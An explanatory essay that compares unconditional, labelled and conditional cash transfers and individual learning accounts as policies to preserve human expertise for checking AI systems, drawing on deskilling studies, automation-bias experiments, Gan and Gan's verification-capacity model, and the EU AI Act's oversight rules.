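# Conditional and Unconditional Transfers as Ways to Preserve Human Expertise after Automation

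## The transfer designs and what they are asked to preserve

A cash transfer is money that a government, or sometimes a charity, gives directly to people without receiving goods or labour in exchange. Most transfer programmes exist to relieve poverty, and many poorer countries also use them to get children into school. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026), written for the Basic Income Earth Network, describes two proposals for who gets the money once machines do the work. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed that people own a share of the productivity AI generates, and Elon Musk has argued for a government-funded "universal high income" in case of mass unemployment.

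People who stop doing a task tend to get worse at it, and people who never do it may never learn. Either way, a society can run short of people who can tell when an AI system is wrong. A government worried about this could give people money unconditionally and trust some of them to keep learning. It could also pay people on condition that they learn, or give them money they can spend only on training. Or it could decide that transfers are the wrong tool and try to preserve skills in the workplace instead.

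### What triggers the payment, what it buys, and who decides

| Design | What triggers payment | What the money may buy | Who decides what counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cash transfer | Belonging to the eligible group | Anything | The recipient |
| Labelled transfer | Belonging to the eligible group | Anything, though the payer names a purpose | The recipient, with a hint from the payer |
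| Conditional cash transfer | Proof of some behaviour, such as attending school or passing a test | Anything | The payer sets the behaviour; the recipient decides the spending |
| Individual learning account | Taking an approved course | Approved training only | The payer approves courses; the holder picks among them |

A conditional transfer restricts what recipients do but not how they spend the money. For example, a mother who meets the condition by sending her children to school can spend the money on a roof. A learning account restricts what the money can be spent on, but it does much less to ensure that the holder learns anything.

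The Marshall Islands, a Pacific state of about 43,000 citizens, runs an unconditional scheme that promises citizens $800 a year in four instalments, regardless of age, occupation or income (Evans, 2026, *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration*). Senator Kitlang Kabua wanted to limit payments to people in need and attach conditions such as keeping children in school. The finance minister, David Paul, replied that the conditions would exclude only a small part of the population and would cost too much to enforce.

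Mexico's PROGRESA, the first conditional cash transfer programme, paid poor households about 20 percent of their consumption and required school attendance. *Turning a Shove into a Nudge?* (Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues, 2015) cites an estimate that selecting households and enforcing the conditions took up 60 percent of PROGRESA's administrative costs. That expense was one reason to try a cheaper design in Morocco, where the education ministry's Tayssir programme paid parents in poor rural areas about 5 percent of a household's annual spending. Headmasters enrolled families at the school, and the ministry described the money as support for education. In the labelled version, payment did not depend on school attendance.

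The same experiment included a conditional version, but parents understood the two versions in much the same way. In the first year, about half the parents in each group believed that payment depended on attendance. By the second year, most parents in each group believed that it did not, so for most of those in the conditional group the transfer was in practice a labeled one.

The standard example of a learning account is France's Compte Personnel de Formation, which credits workers each year with money for approved courses. Singapore's SkillsFuture Credit is similar. *Advancing Adult Skills through Individual Learning Accounts*, a guide for governments from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), stresses that the entitlement belongs to the person and survives a change of job. The account is virtual, meaning the state pays only when the holder takes a course. A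 training voucher is usually a one-off and often requires approval. In Germany, for example, a jobseeker must first get the agreement of the Federal Employment Agency. An earlier OECD review also describes individual savings accounts, which are extremely rare. They hold real money for training and may let people use what is left for other purposes, such as retirement.

Who decides what counts as training could matter a good deal for the skills at issue. The European Union's 2022 recommendation on learning accounts directs the accounts towards "labour-market-relevant training". Someone who wants to keep reading X-rays unaided after hospitals stop paying anyone to do it might struggle to find a course that qualifies.

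### Why most "UBI pilots" do not test a UBI

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular unconditional payment to every individual, whatever their income or work. News reports use the term loosely. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), for instance, applied it to San Francisco Bay Area pilots that paid participants roughly $1,300 a month for one year. A temporary trial that gives unconditional cash to a selected group is more accurately called a "guaranteed-income pilot".

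Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, found 122 guaranteed income pilots in the United States that began between 2017 and 2025, with more than 40,000 recipients. The average pilot paid $616 a month and lasted 18.4 months. Counts vary depending on which programs are included. Hashash, Tellman and Semery-Palumbo (2026), writing in *Right on Time* for the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, put the total at more than 250 over the past decade.

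Organisers rarely open a pilot to everyone. Rodriguez, Kagawa and colleagues reviewed 105 American programmes in *Recent Guaranteed-Income Pilots Offer Lessons for Program Design and Implementation* and found eligibility rules for 95. About 84 percent restricted payment by place of residence and 54 percent by income. Others targeted pregnant women, people leaving prison or young people leaving foster care. Even USBIG, the American basic income network, describes the pilots as "small, targeted, place-bound programs" and objects to treating them as one large experiment in giving everyone money.

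The reasons for this are mostly practical. Private donors fund nearly half of the programmes that Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed, their budgets run out, and organisers want to reach people in need first. But the differences between a pilot and a UBI make it harder to learn from pilots how a UBI would affect expertise.

One problem is how long the payments last. An apprenticeship or a degree takes years, and a person with eighteen months of payments left would be rash to start one relying on that money. Corinth and Mayhew list education and on-the-job training among the choices that a permanent income might change in ways a temporary one would not.

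The other problem is that the participants are mostly not the radiologists, auditors and programmers whose judgement a society would want to keep. In the randomised pilots that reported effects on employment, household income before the payments averaged about $19,000 a year. What a poor parent in Compton does with $500 a month is worth knowing, but it is weak evidence of whether a mid-career accountant would keep up a skill that software had made redundant.

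Neither objection applies to the Marshall Islands scheme, which is universal and meant to last, but its small payments limit its value as a test. One recipient told Evans that the average person there earns less than $200 a week, so the yearly payment is roughly a month's wages and cannot fund much time for study. Even so, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts the scheme's cost at more than 8 percent of GDP and reports a warning from the International Monetary Fund that it could undermine public finances. The OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study, one of the largest and best-run American pilots, paid 1,000 people in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month, but only for three years, so neither programme offers everyone a permanent income large enough to live on.

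### Capability, expertise, credentials and earnings

Advocates of cash often say they mainly want to give people choice. In *Beyond Cash*, a blog post for the United Nations Development Programme, Nematova and Ryu see the promise of the Marshallese scheme more in the choices and opportunities it may create than in the money. This view is close to the "capability approach" to human welfare, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen set out in the 1980s. Sen uses "capability" to mean what a person is really able to do and be. A legal right does not guarantee capability, and neither does income, because people differ in how well they can turn money into a life they value. For example, a wheelchair user in a town without ramps gets less out of the same income than a neighbour who can walk.

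Capability is broader than earnings, credentials or expertise, though it is easily confused with them. In a hypothetical country whose courts have switched to machine interpretation, a court interpreter's *earnings* collapse within months, while the *credential*, a diploma, doesn't change. The interpreter's *expertise*, which includes noticing when the machine has turned "he threatened to" into "he did", probably fades over some years. The *capability* to get a false transcript corrected requires that expertise, a free afternoon, access to the recording and a judge who will listen.

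Higher earnings or more certificates therefore don't show that expertise has increased. Capability and expertise can move in opposite directions. Suppose a basic income lets the interpreter give up languages and open a bakery, a lifelong wish. The interpreter's capability has grown, and the country has one fewer person who can check the machine's work. On Sen's view nothing has gone wrong, but someone mainly concerned with catching AI errors would see a loss. Much of the disagreement over attaching conditions to transfers is about whether they are meant to increase capability or preserve expertise.

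### Oversight and contestation

People check AI systems from two different positions. Oversight means monitoring a system with the competence and authority to correct or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call it a deliberate activity because an organisation has to appoint and train overseers. In their example, doctors make diagnoses using a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans and gives each scan a probability score, and a senior radiologist audits the decisions.

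Contestation means challenging a decision from outside, as an affected person, an expert witness, a journalist or a citizen. Suppose a city uses an AI system to assess housing benefit, and the system cuts off a tenant because it counted a single insurance payout as monthly income. A neighbour who used to work as a benefits clerk spots the mistake in the letter and helps the tenant appeal.

The hospital can schedule practice time for the radiologist, and it has some reason to, since it answers for the diagnoses. No employer has a reason to train the neighbour, but a transfer can still reach them. On the face of it, the case for using transfers is therefore stronger for contestation than for oversight.

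### From a payment to a caught error

Whichever position the checker occupies, a transfer protects people from AI errors only if a whole sequence of things happens.

1. Money reaches a person.
2. The person spends time learning or practising. Rent, childcare and rest are competing uses, and reasonable ones.
3. The time produces skill. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, warn that counting course hours does not establish this.
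4. The skill survives until someone needs it, which usually takes further practice.
5. The person detects a real error without help from the usual automated checker, an ability that Gan and Gan call verification capacity.
6. Someone with authority acts on the discovery. Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer needs control as well as understanding, and that people who carry responsibility without control supply only an illusion of safety.

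The designs support different steps in this sequence. An unconditional transfer secures the first step and leaves the rest to the recipient. A learning account pays for the second. A conditional transfer can reward the second step if the condition is attendance, or the third if it is a test. In principle, a government could also reward the fifth step by paying people to pass a regular test of unaided error detection. No transfer design supplies the authority in step six, which has to come from employers, courts and legislation.

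Most studies of transfers measure only the early steps in the sequence, or a different outcome. Only 52 of the 122 pilots in Corinth and Mayhew's count have published results for individuals, and the OpenResearch study's main findings concern employment, health and consumption. Benhassine and colleagues went further than most by testing mathematics as well as measuring school participation, which they did through surprise visits covering more than 44,000 children. The labelled transfer raised participation a great deal, but its positive effect on mathematics scores was too small to distinguish from chance, so there was no clear evidence that the extra time in school improved skill.

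Studies of the later steps come from settings such as hospitals and flight simulators, and they follow professionals who received no transfer. No published study appears to have given people money and then tested whether they could catch an AI system's mistakes. Any verdict on transfers therefore has to combine evidence about transfers with separate evidence about the later steps, and people disagree about how to connect the two.

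### Four positions

Supporters of unconditional income argue that financial security frees people to learn and to speak up, and that individuals judge better than any ministry which skills are worth keeping. Mureithi's own case rests on purchasing power and the sharing of wealth, so the argument about expertise is an extension of it. Supporters of conditional transfers answer that once a skill stops paying, too few people will keep it up unless a government pays them to and checks that they have. Supporters of learning accounts would reserve the money for training but let each person choose the course, accepting some waste in return for freedom from both employers and officials. A fourth group thinks the ability to check work depends on regular practice on real work, so it would require employers to provide that practice instead of relying on transfers. American regulators already have similar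 rules, requiring recent hours at the controls from nuclear reactor operators and recent landings from airline pilots.

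## What it takes to check an AI system and how the ability is lost

Checking an AI system involves several jobs that vary in difficulty. Gaube and colleagues call the easiest a handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder because the person has to recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it. The hardest is what they call synergy, in which the person trusts the system when it is right and corrects it when it is wrong, well enough that the two together outperform either one alone.

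Someone who has never done the underlying work, or has forgotten how, will struggle with any of these. As early as 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes away the ordinary work that keeps operators ready for abnormal conditions. Gan and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, have modelled this problem. They imagine a company whose staff review changes to an important piece of software, while an automated service does most of the detailed checking. The service works well, so the staff get less practice at finding faults themselves. When it goes down, company policy requires experienced staff to review the changes unaided.

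### Skill as a stock

Gan and Gan treat verification capacity as a stock that drains and refills:

*next period's capacity* = *q* × *current capacity* + *u*

Here *q* is the share of current capacity that survives from one period to the next, and *u* is the capacity added by practice and training that have newly taken effect. When trained staff leave or forget their skills, *q* falls. A transfer might raise *u* by paying for study time, or raise *q* by keeping skilled people from moving into other work.

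People can practise a skill without doing the original job. For some medical skills, simulation combined with deliberate practice has produced better results than traditional clinical training. But simulations may not cover the full range of cases in real work, and Gan and Gan think this should be tested for each task.

### Why a better checker can weaken the people behind it

A reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything, so Gan and Gan fix the share of sound work that reviewers may wrongly reject. In their main illustration, this share is 5 percent. The share of errors reviewers catch then depends on how much evidence they have, which is the sum of the evidence from basic checks that need no special training, human expertise, and the automated checker.

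The unit of evidence is the square of *d′* ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone tells two things apart. *d′* is the share of errors caught minus the share of sound work wrongly rejected, with both shares first converted into standard deviations on a normal curve.

Extra evidence improves detection less when there is already plenty of it. Under the paper's formula, the first unit of human expertise raises detection from about 13 to 30 percent with no automated checker, from about 47 to 59 percent with the weakest checker in the illustration, and from 99.1 to 99.4 percent with the strongest.

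Meanwhile, human expertise takes as much to maintain as before. Training costs money, and checking by hand for practice is slower than using automation. While its checker works, an organisation with an excellent one gets little from spending on human skill, so it cuts back. Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differed only in the quality of their checker. Each had a working checker for a long time and then lost it.

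| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | After five periods | After ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

While it works, the strongest checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8 to 99.3 percent. But the organisation using it does no routine practice, so when the checker first fails, the staff catch only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent in the organisation with the weakest checker. People with no specialised training would catch 12.6 percent. The staff start rebuilding their skill immediately, and most of the gap closes within ten periods.

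The managers in this simulation foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every missed error, yet buying the strongest checker is still their cheapest choice on average. Over a long run in which the checker is out of service a fifth of the time, their organisation misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for an organisation with the weakest checker. During interruptions alone, it misses 41.3 percent, while the organisation with the weakest checker misses 23.0 percent. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether society cares about the average miss rate or the miss rate during interruptions.

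Organisations invest even less in training when other people bear some of the harm from their errors. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors at the start of an interruption, instead of 50 percent. This could be a reason for public funding, because the people who suffer the rest of the harm have no say in the training budget.

All these figures come from a model whose parameters Gan and Gan chose to illustrate the mechanism, not estimated from data, and a "period" has no set length. The mechanism also requires human expertise and automated checking to be substitutes. Some tools instead make expert interpretation more valuable, and improving them could strengthen the reason to train people. An organisation can also protect itself without training anyone. In the simulation, tolerating the wrongful rejection of 20 percent of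 sound work during an interruption raises initial detection from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. In some cases, the organisation could suspend the service until the checker is back.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

Training that begins after the checker fails cannot help with decisions due before the training takes effect. In an example from Gan and Gan, an organisation needs a capacity of 1 to catch enough errors and loses 10 percent of its capacity each period. It has no trainees on the way, and any training it starts when the checker fails adds no capacity until four periods later. Existing staff must therefore cover four decisions, one immediately and one in each of the next three periods.

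If the organisation starts with a capacity of 1, it has 0.9 at the second decision, 0.81 at the third and 0.729 at the fourth. To have 1 left at the fourth, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. The exponent is three, despite the four-period lag, because capacity shrinks only three times before the fourth decision, which is the last that existing staff have to cover.

The reserve needed grows quickly as training takes longer. With an eight-period lag and the same rate of loss, the organisation would need a starting stock of about 2.09, more than twice the capacity it uses. Trainees already in training reduce this requirement. If enough of them qualify to add 0.1 each period, they replace exactly what the organisation loses, and a starting stock of 1 is enough.

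The loss rate is hypothetical, but the timing problem applies to any transfer meant to preserve expertise. If a government waits for a visible failure before paying people to learn, it will be too late, so it would have to pay while the automated checkers were working well and the spending looked unnecessary.

### Whether experts lose skills they once had

The closest real-world evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reviews a study of four Polish centres that introduced such software. Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from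 28.4 percent before to 22.4 percent after.

The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises the published criticisms. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel. The number of adenomas found per procedure also did not fall significantly, which is surprising if the doctors had become worse at seeing them.

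A later trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before they had the software and 27.2 percent after they stopped using it. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 percent before, 39.5 percent with the software and 36.3 percent afterwards. Neither before-and-after difference was statistically significant, though some of the less experienced doctors performed so few procedures in the last phase that the trial could have missed a modest change. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady, but they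 note that doctors may have been improving for other reasons over the three years.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for their other procedures when their unaided detection fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary and disappear some time after doctors stop using the software. On Gan and Gan's account, a temporary loss would still be dangerous, because the damage comes at the start of an interruption. A before-and-after average could easily miss such a short dip.

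Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner and colleagues (2014) used a flight simulator to study how well airline pilots retain manual flying skills. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, automation left pilots' physical control of the aircraft largely intact but weakened related thinking skills, such as diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Finding a fault in an AI's work seems closer to diagnosing a failure than to holding an aircraft level, which suggests that it is one of the skills more easily lost. In a separate study of 126 airline pilots, cited by Gan and Gan, recent flying practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flying experience did. This does not prove that practice is the cause, because pilots who fly more by hand may differ in other ways.

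Some experts feel that their skills are weakening. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 radiation oncology staff whose hospitals had adopted an AI system for planning treatment. Planning became 15 percent faster, but after a few months participants began to say things like "My intuition is rusting", and one specialist admitted to approving plans too quickly. These are self-reports, and the study did not measure whether participants missed more errors.

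### Whether beginners acquire the skill at all

Trainees who rely on AI from the start may never learn the skill in the first place. Medical educators now call this never-skilling, according to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026). Never-skilling is easier to study than deskilling because researchers can teach people something new with or without AI and test them afterwards.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar Python library. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The quiz covered debugging, code reading and concepts, which Shen and Tamkin consider the skills needed to supervise code written by AI.

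Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports in its summary that the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, with the largest gap on debugging. The AI group was not significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin attribute the other group's higher scores to the errors its members had to fix on their own.

Some programmers learned well with AI. Those who asked the assistant for explanations or questioned it about concepts averaged between 65 and 86 percent on the quiz, while those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged between 24 and 39 percent, depending on their approach. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones may simply have asked more questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it cannot show how long the difference lasted.

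*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics pupils. Pupils who practised with a plain version of GPT-4 scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems than pupils without it. Once the researchers took GPT-4 away, the same pupils scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had it. Pupils who practised with a version whose instructions included safeguards for learning scored 127 percent higher in practice than pupils without GPT-4, and the later harm largely disappeared.

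A conditional transfer tied to coursework marks would have rewarded the pupils who practised with plain GPT-4, even though that practice left them worse at mathematics. To pay for skill, a government would need to test people when they aren't using AI.

Neither experiment shows what is happening to a whole workforce. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that nobody can currently tell whether AI erodes skill formation at that scale. AI companies' usage records show how people use the tools, but tests of what people can do without them cover only small groups in particular settings.

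### Skilled people who defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. It can lead people to miss an AI system's errors even when they have lost none of their skill. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a real system would be, so the experiment cannot show how large the effect is in a clinic.

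People can also take the absence of an AI alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined scans with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had not flagged, their median detection rate was 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent when they worked with the AI. The group was small, and the researchers had deliberately made AI errors more common in the test set.

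Training has not reliably removed the bias. Gan and Gan cite a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), who found that the bias affects both experts and novices and that neither training nor instructions prevented it. In a more recent trial in Sánchez's review, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. All of them had taken the course, so we can't tell from the trial whether it helped a little. But using learning accounts to pay for a similar course for everybody might leave much of the problem in place.

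Gan and Gan suggest a way to measure how much deference reduces performance. An organisation would test its staff alone, the checker alone, and then both together. In the model's units, the joint score should equal the sum of the separate scores, so staff who score 2.71 and a checker that scores 6.25 should reach 8.96 together. A lower joint score suggests either that the two rely on the same evidence or that the staff are combining the evidence badly, perhaps by deferring. Testing only the staff's unaided skill would not reveal this shortfall.

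### The competence that European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), this means being able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, stay alert to automation bias, and override or disregard the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

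Neither article's duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, but an amending law that entered into force a few days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. For AI built into other regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Organisations still have a more general duty to support their staff's AI literacy.

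Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone would verify their competence to work when an automated tool is unavailable. An organisation might meet the requirement at first with experienced staff and then let their skills decline.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI can itself erode the ability to check it. People who supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, often approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want companies to rotate overseers and make them stop and think at set moments. Articles 14 and 26 cover only appointed overseers, not people who contest decisions from outside.

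### If AI outperforms every human checker

There may be little point in preserving human checkers if AI becomes better at checking than any of them. Sánchez describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, but GPT-4, which is now an old model, scored 92 percent alone. Margondai and colleagues write that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would do alone. A less accurate human who can override the AI could make the results worse, and paying to keep that person in the job would then do harm.

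The stronger reason to keep human checkers is their independence. In Gan and Gan's model, a checker who is no better than the machine can still help by bringing evidence that the machine lacks or has not used. For example, a former benefits clerk can recognise that an insurance payout was a one-off, even if the AI system is better at assessing claims in general. AI's remaining weak spots are a less durable reason, since Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that the human advantage has been shrinking from benchmark to benchmark.

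A second AI system could also supply independent evidence, and Gan and Gan accept that the human reserve can be small or even zero where another way of checking is good enough. But someone has to establish that it is good enough, since two checkers may rely on the same incorrect reference material. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers compared its predictions with the records of 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw one alert at a time could not have worked out these rates.

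Greater accuracy would not fix every error, either. Obermeyer and colleagues audited an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm selected too few Black patients. It performed its assigned task accurately, but its designers had made a mistake in using spending to measure illness.

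Future AI systems may do much of this auditing too, but people who could assess none of it would have to trust that the machines are better. This is a good reason to keep some people who can design tests and question what a system is for, but a weaker reason to keep large numbers who can read every scan as well as the software can. Margondai and colleagues expect human work to shift towards specifying tasks and verifying results, but have so far found little sign of this in labour-market data. If they are right, paying people to keep practising the old task could preserve the wrong skill. The old and new skills are hard to separate, though, because someone who has never read scans will have trouble judging a disputed one.

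## The case for unconditional income

If nobody can be sure which skills people will need for checking AI, a government could give everyone some financial security and let them decide what to learn. Supporters of unconditional income rarely make this argument. The philosophers mostly write about freedom and the technology executives about lost wages. But their writing contains five claims that would support it: financial insecurity leaves less room for learning, people choose what to learn better than officials do, nobody can forecast which skills will be needed, conditional programs miss some people, and a secure income lets people say no and speak up.

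### Freedom to say yes and no

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs has promoted a basic income since 1982, lately with the political scientist Yannick Vanderborght. In *Basic income*, they argue that such an income gives people more power to choose their work.

An unconditional income continues when the recipient earns money, which makes it easier to accept a low-paid job that offers useful training. Recipients can also more easily refuse a low-paid job that has no prospects, because they have no duty to work. They could then give more weight to "what they need to learn" when choosing an occupation. This is the most promising part of the theory for preserving expertise. For example, a school leaver could afford to take a poorly paid traineeship checking accounts by hand.

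Supporters disagree about how large the payment must be. The philosopher Karl Widerquist defines freedom as "the power to say no" in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income*. In *Why we demand an unconditional basic income* (2011), he argues that support must cover basic needs. Van Parijs and Vanderborght would start lower. They mention proposals of about €600 a month in Belgium and €500 in France, and say such partial incomes often fall below the official poverty line.

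Advocates of unconditional income object to conditions partly on grounds of neutrality. Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2019), in *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?*, argue that most income in rich countries is a kind of gift, much of it from earlier generations, and that everyone has a claim to a fair share. A state that shared it only among people who work would favour one idea of a good life. They add that a state could in principle pay people according to how often they pray or jump on one foot. Paying only people who keep up their radiology skills would raise the same objection.

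### Security and time to learn

*UBI was already justified*, an opinion article published by the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN) in June 2026, argues that a basic income "makes education realistic" because people can retrain for an economy changed by AI without panic, whereas training without an income is "homework assigned during a crisis". In a Le Monde interview, *Pour éviter que l’IA ne crée de l’exclusion* (2026), Van Parijs similarly argues that a basic income makes it easier for people to cut their hours or stop work for a while, and so change direction before they lose their jobs.

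A monthly payment of €600 would cover the loss for someone who takes home €2,400 a month and gives up about €480 of it to work one day less a week. But the government also has to raise the money, and Van Parijs and Vanderborght accept that high earners would pay in more than they received. A hospital radiologist would probably end up with less money than before, and so no more time to study. The radiologist would gain insurance, since the payment would continue if the job disappeared. Security is therefore a better argument for supporting trainees and people who have already lost work than for supporting experts still in their jobs.

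Even for trainees, the payment only makes learning possible. Neither the BIEN article nor Van Parijs tries to estimate how many trainees would use it to learn.

### Who should choose what people learn

Van Parijs and Vanderborght presume that people should be free to spend a minimum income as they like, and the BIEN article rejects "paternalistic vouchers". Another argument is that recipients may have information the state lacks. A former benefits clerk knows which kinds of letter tend to contain mistakes, and a ministry drawing up a list of approved courses probably does not. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the general point that regulators often lack the information they need for complicated trade-offs.

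But people can know what is worth learning for their own benefit and still have no reason to learn what others need them to know. If the clerk's knowledge mainly protects the neighbours, the clerk may sensibly let it go. Van Parijs and Vanderborght recognise this problem in schooling. They would let the state provide education directly up to secondary level, partly because an educated citizenry is a public good. The same reasoning could justify free adult training in how to check AI.

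Their 2019 reply to critics contains a thought experiment that supports the same conclusion. If you knew nothing about your own characteristics and would have only the basic income to live on, how much of it would you want as free or subsidised education and health care? Someone who might turn out to be a tenant whose housing benefit was wrongly cancelled could well give up a little cash so that other people learn to spot the error.

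Uncertainty about the future is a better reason to let individuals choose which skills to keep. Anthropic has several times set safety requirements for itself in advance, and Amodei says that following a fixed list can easily mean spending 95 percent of the effort on requirements that hardly matter while missing some of the biggest risks. A government's list of oversight skills could go wrong in the same way.

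Suppose that 1,000 people are each willing to keep up one skill, and that any one of 200 skills might turn out to be the one society needs. If people spread themselves evenly, each skill has five people. If the government picks 20 skills, each of those has 50 people and the other 180 have none. The even spread is safer if five people are enough to preserve a skill and officials can do little better than guess which one will be needed.

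People wouldn't spread themselves evenly across skills, because they look at the same salaries and job adverts. Once machines read most X-rays, few people will choose to learn to read them, so individual choice may leave the largest gaps where automation has gone furthest. A government can also revise its list as it learns more, though Amodei warns that legislation is much harder to change than a company's voluntary rules. The forecasting argument is therefore stronger against a short list fixed in law than against a broad one that an agency updates every year.

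### People whose loss fits no category

Conditional welfare requires officials to decide who qualifies, and the BIEN article gives three examples of people they would miss. A designer loses contracts without counting as unemployed, a junior lawyer never gets hired, and a teacher keeps the job but has to produce twice as much for the same pay. A universal payment reaches all three without anyone having to prove that AI caused the harm.

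Targeted programmes often miss people. Van Parijs and Vanderborght cite an official French report from 2014 in which only about half of those entitled to the country's means-tested minimum income received it. Andrew Yang, who sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020 on a promise of $1,000 a month for every American adult, noted in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) that eight months after the United States authorised $46.5 billion in pandemic aid for renters, 89 percent of it remained undistributed.

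Those programmes tested for need, but a payment for learning doesn't have to. A government could offer it to anybody who passes a test of finding errors without help, whether or not AI has harmed them. Some people would still miss out because of the paperwork, but the designer and the teacher would both be eligible.

The junior lawyer, by contrast, cannot find a firm that offers the work through which lawyers learn. A basic income would let the lawyer accept a very low wage. But if AI does a junior's work for almost nothing, and supervising a trainee takes up a partner's time, the firm may not want a trainee even for free. The BIEN article describes the collapse of the "pipeline that used to turn beginners into experts", and cash alone would not rebuild it.

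### Refusing bad work and speaking up

An income that no employer can take away might also help people act on what they know. Suppose a hospital tells a radiologist to approve AI-read scans faster than anyone could check them. With a basic income, the radiologist could refuse or report the hospital with less fear of ending up destitute, a protection that training cannot provide.

Van Parijs and Vanderborght write mainly about refusing bad jobs, so applying their argument to reporting errors extends it. They also concede that a basic income may add little to the bargaining power of people with valuable talents, education or strong union backing. A payment of €600 a month would not cover most radiologists' mortgages. It would do more for a low-paid claims clerk who checks an AI system's decisions and whom the employer could replace next week. Both would still depend on whoever pays the income,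 which matters when they want to challenge a decision made by the government.

### What the leaders of AI companies propose

Some leaders of AI companies have also proposed payments to everyone, though mostly for other reasons. In an April 2026 post, reproduced in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, Elon Musk predicted that machines would produce so much that a universal high income would not cause inflation. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, summarizes the leaders' aims as supporting demand and political stability. A payment can support demand whatever people spend it on, so this argument gives no reason to expect people to learn more.

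Sam Altman, once a strong supporter of UBI, said in an April 2026 interview reported by Asia Business Daily that he believed in the idea less than before. According to Knight, Altman now thinks fixed cash payments alone are not enough, and prefers "universal basic compute" (a share of AI computing power) or public wealth funds that give citizens a stake in AI companies.

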